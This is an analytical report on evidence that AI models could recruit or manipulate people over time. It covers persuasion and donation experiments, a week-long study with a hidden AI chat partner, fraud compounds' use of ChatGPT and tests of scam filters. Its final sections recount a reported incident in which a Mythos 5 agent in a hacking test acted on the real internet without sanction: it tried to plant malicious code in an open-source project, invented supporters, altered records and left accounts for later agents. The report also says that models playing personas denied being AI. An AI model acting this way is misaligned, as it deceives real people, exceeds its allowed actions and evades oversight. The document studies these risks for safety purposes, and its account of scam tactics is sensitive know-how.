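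Akbulut and colleagues used a sequence of requests that resembles the foot-in-the-door technique. Participants in the policy experiments could say they were willing to sign a petition, then write a short statement of support, and could also donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. But the researchers scripted these requests, and the model did not choose when to make them. No group received only the largest request, so the results don't show whether the smaller ones made any difference.

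### From agreement to action

The best evidence on the decisive request comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared an AI with human debaters and fundraisers. The AI moved people further, even though its human opponents had an unusually good chance of beating it. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies they would argue about, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

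Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted someone's opinion and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their average effect rose by one point, which was not statistically significant. Across the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

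Changing an opinion may not change behaviour, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment matters. They cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated, and in which conversations full of information did less to produce political action. In the donation experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve.

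Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more of their £1 bonus, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from these figures. However, much of the difference came from larger gifts. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points more than the canvassers did. That share is probably more relevant to espionage, because handing over a password is a yes-or-no decision.

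A donation is a weak test of whether someone would betray a duty. The participants had made no promise about the bonus and were free to keep it or give it away. Nearly everyone approves of giving to a children's charity, so a persuader only has to supply reasons for something the target already considers good. But an employee who lets an outsider into a protected system breaks a promise, harms people they know and may lose their job. The employee also has to hide it afterwards and may have been trained to refuse.

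A test in which a model tries to talk volunteers into revealing a password would come closer to espionage recruitment, especially if a teammate lost money whenever a volunteer gave in. Volunteers who gave in would then be letting someone down, though the stakes would still be tiny compared with those of a real breach.

None of these experiments tests handling or a hand-over to a new operator, because the relationship ended with the session. The effects later faded, but this was not a failure of handling, since the AI made no attempt to keep in touch.

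### What Google DeepMind has found since 2024

Google DeepMind's evaluations now measure participants' actions as well as their opinions. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants first gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About two-thirds of them then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, and the rest read cards that favoured one side. The model's hidden goal was to win people over to a particular choice. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics in half of the conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

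| Topic | Where the AI groups differed from the card readers | Where the researchers detected no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened their view, changed sides or agreed to sign a petition | Donating part of a bonus |
| Finance | More people strengthened their view, changed sides or invested part of a bonus | Asking to talk to a financial adviser |
| Health | More people changed sides, but only when the model had instructions to manipulate; without them, fewer strengthened their view | Paying for a trial of the supplement, or asking to talk to a health adviser |

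In the policy conversations, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its messages with at least one manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change how participants responded. Screening out every prompt that asked for manipulation would therefore not have prevented most of the effect on policy views. Part of that effect may come from honest argument, since the researchers counted any change in belief or behaviour.

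The policy result also contrasts with the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. When Gemini argued for or against a policy, people became more willing to sign a petition about it but not detectably more willing to give money. In the donation experiment, Claude argued for the donation itself, and people gave more. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that persuading people of a view doesn't automatically get them to take the action an operator wants, so the operator may have to persuade them to take that action directly.

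Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with cards, so their results don't show whether a person would have done better or worse. The cards about supplements took the form of reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may have made the model look weaker on health. The model's built-in caution about medical subjects may also have contributed, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US, so a reassuring result from one country may not apply in another.

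These experiments are part of a formal process. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. Such a level is a threshold beyond which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The manipulation level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as exploratory.

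Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro says the company sets its capability thresholds by tracing the main paths to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. This is similar to deriving skills from the stages of recruitment. The experiments are hard to relate to these thresholds, because a few minutes of chat about a fictional supplement leave most of the path to severe harm untested.

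### Reading reactions and planning ahead

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story. One character puts an object in a box, another moves it while the first is out of the room, and the reader must say where the first character will look for it. Results for language models conflict. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports success on harder problems about what one person thinks another believes. Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) reports that models failed after small changes to the problems. Since models have probably read many such stories in training, a correct answer to a familiar one is weak evidence of understanding.

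An operator also has to find out what the target believes, perhaps by asking, and use it to decide what to say next, rather than just answer questions about a story. Researchers call this planning theory of mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced MindGames, a multi-step persuasion task, to test it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) assesses whether models can induce beliefs by planning actions instead of talking.

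The other experiments are consistent with the idea that models can persuade without much insight into their targets. The AI partners in the closeness study could not react to participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of their models' advantage to the number of claims the models made. A low score on theory of mind would therefore be poor evidence that a model can't persuade people in a short conversation.

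Influence that proceeds in stages may differ from what these experiments tested, because their participants had agreed to take part and had little reason to report anything. A model that talked too much or pressed too hard might score a few points lower on persuasion in an experiment, but the same mistake could end a real recruitment operation.

The best-known measure of whether models can carry out long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by May 2026, so the measure can no longer show how far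 ahead the strongest models are.

The sixteen-hour horizon counts working time, so it is closer to a six-month recruitment than it may sound. An officer who met a target for two hours every fortnight would spend only about 26 hours with them in half a year, though preparation and reports would add many more. A bigger problem for the comparison is that METR's tasks mainly involve software, where a program that doesn't work usually fails at once and the model can try again. A target who has become suspicious may say nothing for weeks, and the operator can't restore the earlier relationship as a programmer can restore an earlier version of the code. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can stay on course through many steps, but only indirect evidence that it can plan around another person.

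Most evidence on avoiding discovery concerns whether targets notice that something is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims made in their conversations and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The share of false claims correlated with this suspicion at only 0.05, so participants could hardly tell. However, they had only a few minutes and no particular reason to check, whereas a company's investigators would have the whole log and could take their time.

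The researchers didn't ask the models in any of these persuasion experiments to hide their methods from a reviewer, so the results don't show whether the models could. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse and deals with stealth and situational awareness separately, under misalignment. That division works when a criminal uses a model to manipulate someone, because the model doesn't need to hide from its user. But a model recruiting someone for its own purposes would need to manipulate the target and conceal the effort in the same messages.

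## Experiments in which a model keeps up a relationship for days or weeks

A single-session experiment cannot test how well a model remembers last week's conversation, revives a lapsed contact or uses a friendship to ask for a favour. The closest test is a seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which participants did not know that one of their two chat partners was an AI. Several larger experiments have lasted three to five weeks, but their participants knew they were using an AI, and the AI had no covert goal.

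### A week with a hidden AI

Thirty-two people, mostly from one university's community, enrolled and 22 finished. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Participants messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person working for the university and the other was an AI that claimed to be human. Both followed a seven-day agenda based on fraudsters' training material, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform of a real fraud.

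Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the AI's messages. The scaffolding around it mainly summarised earlier days to give it a memory, delayed its replies, and restarted the conversation after a long silence if the participant seemed open to it. A plain chatbot waits for the user to write first and may have no record of the day before.

Participants rated their trust in each partner before they learned that one was an AI. The AI scored higher on every measure, but not every difference was statistically significant. In the table, the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

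| Measure | What participants rated | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether the chats made them feel connected and less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Whether they felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | The average of these scales | 0.007 |

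Running five tests makes a chance finding more likely, but the results for emotional trust and overall trust would pass even a stricter threshold of 0.01. The AI's lead on keeping promises may be due to chance, although a sample of 22 can easily be too small to detect a real difference. A spy needs to trust a handler's promises at least as much as he needs a sympathetic listener, because a spy who doubted promises of safety would have little reason to keep taking risks.

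Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. Gressel and colleagues call this nearly twice as many as the human partners received, but a 70% share would be 2.3 times as many and an 80% share four times. The difference partly reflects the AI's availability. It answered within minutes and could restart a lapsed chat, while even a person doing this as part of their job has other things to attend to. A fraud gang would benefit from that availability too, but it isn't evidence of conversational skill.

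### Ten people against four

Of the 22 participants, the AI persuaded 46% to install its app and the human partners persuaded 18%, which works out to ten people and four people. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's rate significantly higher, but they don't name the statistical test they used or report how many people installed both apps.

The overlap matters because every participant received both requests. Someone who agreed to both, or to neither, provides no evidence about which partner was more persuasive. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no answers, therefore counts only the people who agreed to one request and refused the other.

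If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of those six people would have been equally likely to choose either one, and the chance of all six choosing the same partner is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If nobody installed both apps, the split is ten to four, and equally persuasive partners would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

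| Installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is significant only if the groups who installed each app overlapped completely. If the two decisions were unrelated, we would expect about two people to have installed both. Some people are more obliging than others, so the real overlap may be larger, but the compliance result is suggestive at best.

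The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier as a friend's project. Some participants may simply have preferred a productivity app. Swapping the apps for half of the participants could have tested this.

The human partners were probably less effective than real fraudsters. They had six hours of training over two days, whereas workers in fraud compounds may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this difference. The AI earned more trust than the university staff in their study, but a comparison with experienced operators could turn out differently.

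The ten withdrawals are harder to interpret. The researchers attribute them to lack of time or interest rather than harm. Each participant had both an AI and a human partner, so each withdrawal removed someone from both sides of the comparison. But if some people left because they found the AI tiresome, the 22 who stayed would be those who liked it better. Real targets also sometimes escape by losing interest. If all ten withdrawals count as refusals, compliance falls to 31% for the AI and about 13% for the human partners.

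Participants who stayed had less reason to be careful than people contacted by a stranger would. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, and the instructions required participants to keep chatting every day. Neither partner had to persuade participants to keep replying after the first few messages, which is when many real targets stop. Participants may also have installed the apps because they assumed the request was part of the research.

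The age of the models may have had the opposite effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and GPT-4o, which wrote the summaries, dates from 2024. The AI's advantage might be larger if the experiment were repeated with current models.

### Which skills the week tested

Of all the skills, the experiment tested rapport best, and the AI did well at it. Its lapses in consistency did surprisingly little damage to otherwise pleasant relationships. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, which would look serious in a laboratory test, but people readily accepted its apologies for being forgetful. A contradiction in a spy's cover story might have worse consequences, because the target would have much more to fear.

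Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was a machine, but nearly all of them decided it wasn't. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias. Hindsight may have made the clues seem obvious, but guessing alone would have produced about 11 correct answers, so there must have been real clues. The debriefing may have supplied one by describing the AI as designed to build trust, which pointed to the more attentive partner. Still, participants had no reason to look for a machine during the week, whereas a trained target might.

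The AI also got some participants to agree to a small request. But the researchers had chosen the targets, supplied the false identity and written each day's agenda, so the model didn't have to find anyone or devise a plan. It also didn't ask participants to give up much. The researchers say the 46% figure does not predict how many people would lose money.

The experiment ended with the first request, so it couldn't test handling. This limitation matters more for espionage than for romance baiting, where senior staff run the later stages.

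### Attachment to an openly labelled AI

Researchers can run longer experiments when they don't have to deceive anyone. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest versions joked, described feelings and showed personal interest in the user.

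The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of a model that differed in warmth. On scales from 0 to 100, people with a warmer version reported feeling about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 10 points more connected and understood, than people with a colder one. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version, and very warm behaviour seems to have put people off.

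Over the month, participants' sadness at parting from the AI rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, mostly because of the final week, when they were about to lose access. They also came to feel less understood by the AI, and the warm versions' lead in how engaging they were shrank from 11 points to 4. An operator's charm might therefore work less well by the fourth week, even though the target had become more reluctant to leave.

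Individual responses varied around these averages. About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting from the AI while enjoying it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. An operator who could choose among thousands of users would care more about these susceptible people than about the average.

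Participants also became more open about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned some to discuss personal and emotional topics and others to discuss British politics. The emotional group was about 4 points more comfortable sharing personal information after the first week and 9 points more comfortable after the fourth. Such openness would help an operator assess a target even if it did not make the target more loyal.

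Participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment clearly noticed when the AI could recall earlier conversations, but surprisingly, this mostly made no difference to their attachment. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports a similar result for 992 people who asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Closeness increased with each session, whether or not the AI remembered the previous ones. Memory probably matters more when an operator has a false identity to protect, because an openly labelled AI has no cover story to contradict.

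People can become more attached to an AI without becoming more dependent on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a five-week experiment from 2024 in which people assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes reported more attachment but no measurable increase in dependency. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. After the first week, their emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

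In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were more dependent on it and lonelier by the end. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so those who were already becoming dependent may have used it more. The trial also had no comparison group without AI.

### What people did

A person can feel attached to an AI without being willing to do anything for it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that people's preferences for emotional support shifted substantially towards AI after a month of personal or open-ended conversations, but warns that these self-reports may not match how people behave.

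Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end of the month, and 44% did. In a separate group that had talked to an AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. The warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes on average than the cold ones, partly because the coldest version received many too. Saying goodbye is also a very small sacrifice, and some people may have done it out of politeness.

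Time spent with the AI is another measure of behaviour. Fang and colleagues asked people to use it for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes, with little change over the four weeks, and those using the text version averaged less than five. Most participants did roughly what the study asked and showed little sign of wanting more. Some averaged far more, up to nearly 28 minutes a day, so the overall average again doesn't reflect a minority who may be more vulnerable.

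Companion apps attract people who want a relationship, but many of them later leave. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Nearly two-thirds of the original 1,182 did not answer the second survey, so the true share who stopped could be quite different.

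Evidence on isolation is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Every other day, some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI, which affirmed whatever they thought, and others with a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale) but spent no less time with other people.

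*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) did find a change in behaviour when a browser extension blocked AI assistants for a randomly chosen group. The two results are compatible, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared two styles of AI, whereas the blocking experiment compared using AI with giving it up. The AI had no instructions to separate users from their friends in either experiment, so an operator who was trying to do so might have a larger effect.

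People seem to act on advice from an AI when it is for their own benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control figure is high for people who only discussed hobbies, so the difference of 16 percentage points is more informative than the 75.6%.

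More than 60% of people said they had followed even the advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes. Nobody checked whether they had, and following career advice is very different from harming an employer. The effects came from one conversation, so the study doesn't show whether a longer relationship makes people more compliant.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested whether people would accept an AI's suggestions after five days of conversation with it. Participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, could accept ideas from the AI, and believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. People whose AI had remembered them accepted no more of its impossible ideas than people whose AI had not. They accepted slightly more of its plausible ideas, but this finding was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for multiple tests. Everyone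 in the comparison had spent five days with an AI, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the relationship.

People may also trust an AI more without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. Hackenburg and colleagues did raise donations with an AI, perhaps because their AI argued for a charity rather than giving advice. The strong trust ratings in the seven-day experiment are therefore not enough to show an effect on compliance.

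### Why researchers can't test the whole process on people

Ethics boards sometimes approve experiments that deceive participants. The board that approved Gressel and colleagues' experiment accepted that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, that telling participants the truth beforehand would have defeated the purpose, and that no honest method would have worked. It also required the researchers to explain the deception at the end and let participants delete their data.

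A full test would fail the condition on risk, because harm to the target is the outcome researchers would need to measure. A debriefing could not restore a friendship the participant had given up or undo a betrayal of their employer. Even after a week of platonic chat, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

Consent doesn't solve this problem. People who agree to take part in a mock recruitment know that the betrayal isn't real, so they feel much less of the fear and guilt that a real source has to overcome. People who don't know about the recruitment haven't agreed to it. The target's family and employer could also suffer harm, and asking for their consent would alert the people the operator is supposed to hide from.

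Safety rules would also keep researchers from collecting the most relevant data. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress, reviewed the chats twice a day and planned to pause both of a participant's conversations if they saw signs of moderate distress. They limited the experiment to seven days partly to reduce the risk of emotional attachment. No participant became distressed. In a longer and harsher experiment, the same rules would probably interrupt many conversations just as the manipulation began to work.

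Other researchers accept similar limits. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied AI systems with incentives hidden from the user. It excluded scenarios with potentially extreme or illegal harms, and participants were told about the deception afterwards.

### What simulated targets can and can't replace

Researchers can instead have a person play the target, as in a role-play experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. That person can misunderstand, object or lose patience as a real target might, but has no job or friendship at stake.

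Researchers can also use a second model as the target. Nobody gets hurt, so they can let the operator continue to the harmful request and repeat the experiment thousands of times. This makes simulation useful for testing skills that depend mostly on the operator, such as consistency and planning. Researchers could remove the memory or re-engagement software and measure how much worse the operator does.

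Researchers can also use simulated conversations to test whether safety filters detect scams. Gressel and colleagues could not ethically send real victims' messages to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 generate 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers then ran the conversations through safety filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's filter flagged the most, at 18.8%, but every flag from all three filters was a mistake, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment.

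The result exposes a weakness in filters that look for openly harmful messages. It doesn't show that a human investigator would miss the fraud, especially since the generated conversations stopped before the fraudster would take the victim's money.

Simulation is much less useful for finding out whether a person would give in. A simulated target's resistance depends on how its designers built it. A model trained to be helpful may agree too readily, while one instructed to resist may hold out longer than any human. Researchers also have to decide how loneliness, a promotion or a suspicious spouse would affect the target, and they have little data to guide them.

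Comparing a simulation with real people can correct some of these errors. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) combines a simulated target with experiments on human participants. Language models act as the persuader in the human experiments, form parts of the simulated target and rate how human the transcripts look, so the study could miss errors that the models share.

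Even a simulation that closely matches these participants has been tested only on conversations that researchers can ethically hold with people, which are mostly short and low-stakes. Researchers could not check whether it correctly predicts how an engineer would respond if a friend of six months asked for access to a protected server.

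## Field evidence: fraud compounds, misuse reports and incidents

Fraud gangs don't need ethics approval, so their work shows which tasks operators are willing to give a language model when real money depends on the result. Gressel and colleagues studied this work by interviewing 145 insiders and 5 victims of romance baiting between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

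The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the region. To protect the interviewees, they took detailed notes instead of recording, so nobody can check a quotation. Two researchers separately coded a shared subset of the interviews and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). This is good evidence that they read the notes in the same way, though the interviewees could still have been mistaken.

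### How the compounds divide the work

Gressel and colleagues call the three phases of the fraud Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook phase, workers contact large numbers of strangers, for example with a text that seems to have reached the wrong number. Within the first few conversations, they have to learn each person's job, family situation, daily routine and investing experience. The team then decides whether to continue.

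The gangs look for people who have money and seem easy to manipulate, for example because they are lonely or reply quickly. Workers drop anyone who has little money, rarely answers, keeps raising doubts or doesn't warm to them. Moving on to an easier target takes much less skill than winning over a particular official.

Workers encourage promising targets to move to an encrypted app. This begins to isolate the target and takes the conversation away from the dating or social media site that might have detected the fraud.

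The Line phase lasts for weeks or months. Workers message the target often, share an invented life story and gradually mention their supposed success as investors. Much of this is scripted. One Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting prepared dialogue, although the training also covered personality types and how to give the target "emotional value". Another survivor played a businesswoman in a trade that most men would ask little about. An identity that attracts few questions is easier to keep consistent, so the managers had made the job less demanding before AI models were involved.

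In the Sinker phase, senior staff bring the victim onto the fake investment platform. When the victim tries to withdraw more than the small early "profits", the platform charges made-up fees or freezes the account. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had drawn and staffing figures that human resources staff confirmed. About 260 people (87%) worked on the Hook and Line phases. The remaining 40 or so also handled strategy, technology and money laundering, so only some of them can have specialised in taking the money.

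The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from a single division. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in four countries, and other gangs may have quite different proportions. The finding that senior specialists handle the last phase is much better supported, since insiders reported it throughout the 145 interviews.

### What the workers use ChatGPT for

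Gressel and colleagues began asking systematically about AI in late 2024, so their evidence on it comes from 34 insiders. All 34 said they used ChatGPT every day. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

At least three-quarters of the 34 people described each of three tasks. The first was polishing rough drafts to suit the persona, such as an upper-class professional. The second was translation, which let workers write to targets in languages including Arabic, Spanish and French. The third was drafting replies, for which workers pasted in the target's latest messages or the whole chat. The researchers report broad bands instead of exact counts for these tasks, so the figures don't show whether all 34 people did all three.

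A worker who uses a model to polish or translate messages still decides what to say. Drafting a reply from the chat history requires more of the model, which has to infer the target's mood and choose what would keep the conversation going. The worker still decides whether to send the reply and when the target is ready for the next phase. In 2025, models were therefore already helping to build rapport through individual messages, but people still managed the relationships.

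Automation beyond this was less common. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described pilot projects, such as using a model to vary the opening messages or to help one worker keep several conversations going at once. Gressel and colleagues cite reports of gangs automating the Hook phase, but none of a gang automating the whole Line phase or the entire fraud. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

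That explanation can be true even though the paper describes the compounds as expensive and hard to run. A gang that already has the buildings, guards and official protection pays little extra for one more captive worker. A new gang would have to pay for all of it, so it might find a model cheaper from the start. If so, the first fully automated operations may come from newcomers rather than the large compounds.

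The price comparison may also be out of date. The interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected falling prices and police raids to push gangs towards automation. Over the previous year, they had seen gangs automate more of the Hook phase and the beginning of the Line phase. The interviews can't support the researchers' claim about the "inevitability" of full automation, but they do show that the gangs have software teams and a reason to attempt it.

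Nobody reported full automation, but that is weak evidence that it wasn't happening. A gang that had replaced its workers with software would have few trafficked people left to escape and describe it. Low-level workers might also not know what a technical team elsewhere in the building was doing. The AI specialists would know, but they have a reason to make their work sound impressive. The workers are more reliable about the daily copying and pasting, because they did it themselves and had little to gain by inventing it.

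### What developers can see

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic sees only the worker's exchanges with its model. When a worker asks for a friendlier version of one sentence, the request looks much like one from somebody writing to a partner in a second language. The company can't see whether the worker sent the sentence or what the target did next. It sees more when the worker pastes in a whole chat, but the chat will usually be pleasant small talk, because the senior staff haven't yet asked for money.

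A developer's misuse report can be good evidence that a gang used its model to write messages. Showing that the model ran the relationship with the victim would usually take evidence from outside the company, such as the victim's phone or the gang's own software. False recruiters like those the Five Eyes agencies warn about are even harder to recognise from requests alone, because asking a model to write a job advert for a policy analyst is an ordinary request.

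Safety filters have a similar weakness. Meta's Llama Guard 3 was one of the filters that missed the simulated romance baiting in Gressel and colleagues' tests, but it flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams and 75.6% of simulated online-shopping scams. Tax scams tend to involve threats and urgent demands, which are easier to detect than affection. If companies find misuse with similar tools, their published cases will underrepresent slow, friendly manipulation relative to crude fraud.

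The researchers also tested whether models would admit to being AI while playing one of the personas. They asked three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five direct questions 20 times each. No model admitted it in any of the 300 answers, so a suspicious target could not have found out by asking these questions. With no admissions in 100 answers per model, each model's true rate for these questions is probably below about 3%. The researchers informed the companies in August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

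Companies that report on misuse of their own products also have mixed motives. They benefit from showing that they catch criminals, but not from showing how many they missed. The individual cases may be accurate, but the number reported is a poor measure of how common the misuse is.

### An agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer

In the compounds, a person sets the goal and chooses the deception, but in July 2026 an AI agent devised its own deception during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test measured hacking skills by having agents look for protected data in a simulated company network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations.

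Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Maintainers of such projects decide which outside changes to accept, so the agent needed a person's approval. It offered a change that combined a genuine bug fix with the hidden code, and kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

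The agent invented several people to support its request, including a user of the software who claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent altered the record of its changes. It also claimed that the harmful part was an accident, and it timed further endorsements to look independent, as The Record reports. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

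| Skill | What the agent did | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Found two developers through chance matches of names | Neither had any connection to the exercise |
| Assessment | Researched both developers and estimated when one would be online | Helped with timing, but did not win anyone over |
| Credible identity | Invented several supporters | Did not convince the maintainer |
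| Reading reactions | Changed the code and its explanation when challenged | Kept pressing after a public warning |
| Planning | Pursued one plan through many steps | The plan rested on a false premise |
| Avoiding discovery | Altered the record and posted false endorsements | A bystander exposed the code, and AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic |
| Hand-over | Left accounts and instructions for other agents | Later agents found and used them |

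The agent was much better at carrying out individual steps than at judging whether they made sense. Its plan relied on an automatic update to carry the malicious code from the project to a machine inside the test. The project had nothing to do with the test, so the agent would have gained nothing even if the maintainer had agreed.

The hand-over is more surprising because separate runs normally share no memory. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents continued its work using those messages and the accounts it had left. They took over materials rather than a relationship, as the maintainer had no trust in the first agent that could carry over to the second.

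The false endorsements are an attempt at social proof, but the agent seems to have skipped the slow part of recruitment. Published accounts describe pressure and invented support, with nothing like the weeks of friendship that come before a request in romance baiting. The failure therefore doesn't show whether a more patient approach would have worked.

It also matters that other people could inspect the code, because they could judge whether the change was safe without deciding whether the agent was honest. A fraud victim looking at a fake trading site has no such check, and neither does an employee whose colleague gives a plausible reason for needing a password. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

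The numbers are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, but The Hacker News points out that the institute had not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Later agents also reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs influenced each other. Many of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so there were far fewer than 19 separate decisions to deceive someone.

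The test conditions made the behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task by the intended route. But AISI says some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or specifically told them not to.

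### Whether the agent thought the people were real

According to AISI's later investigation, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" during the attack and reasoned that they were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this explanation by recreating the situation in simulation. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

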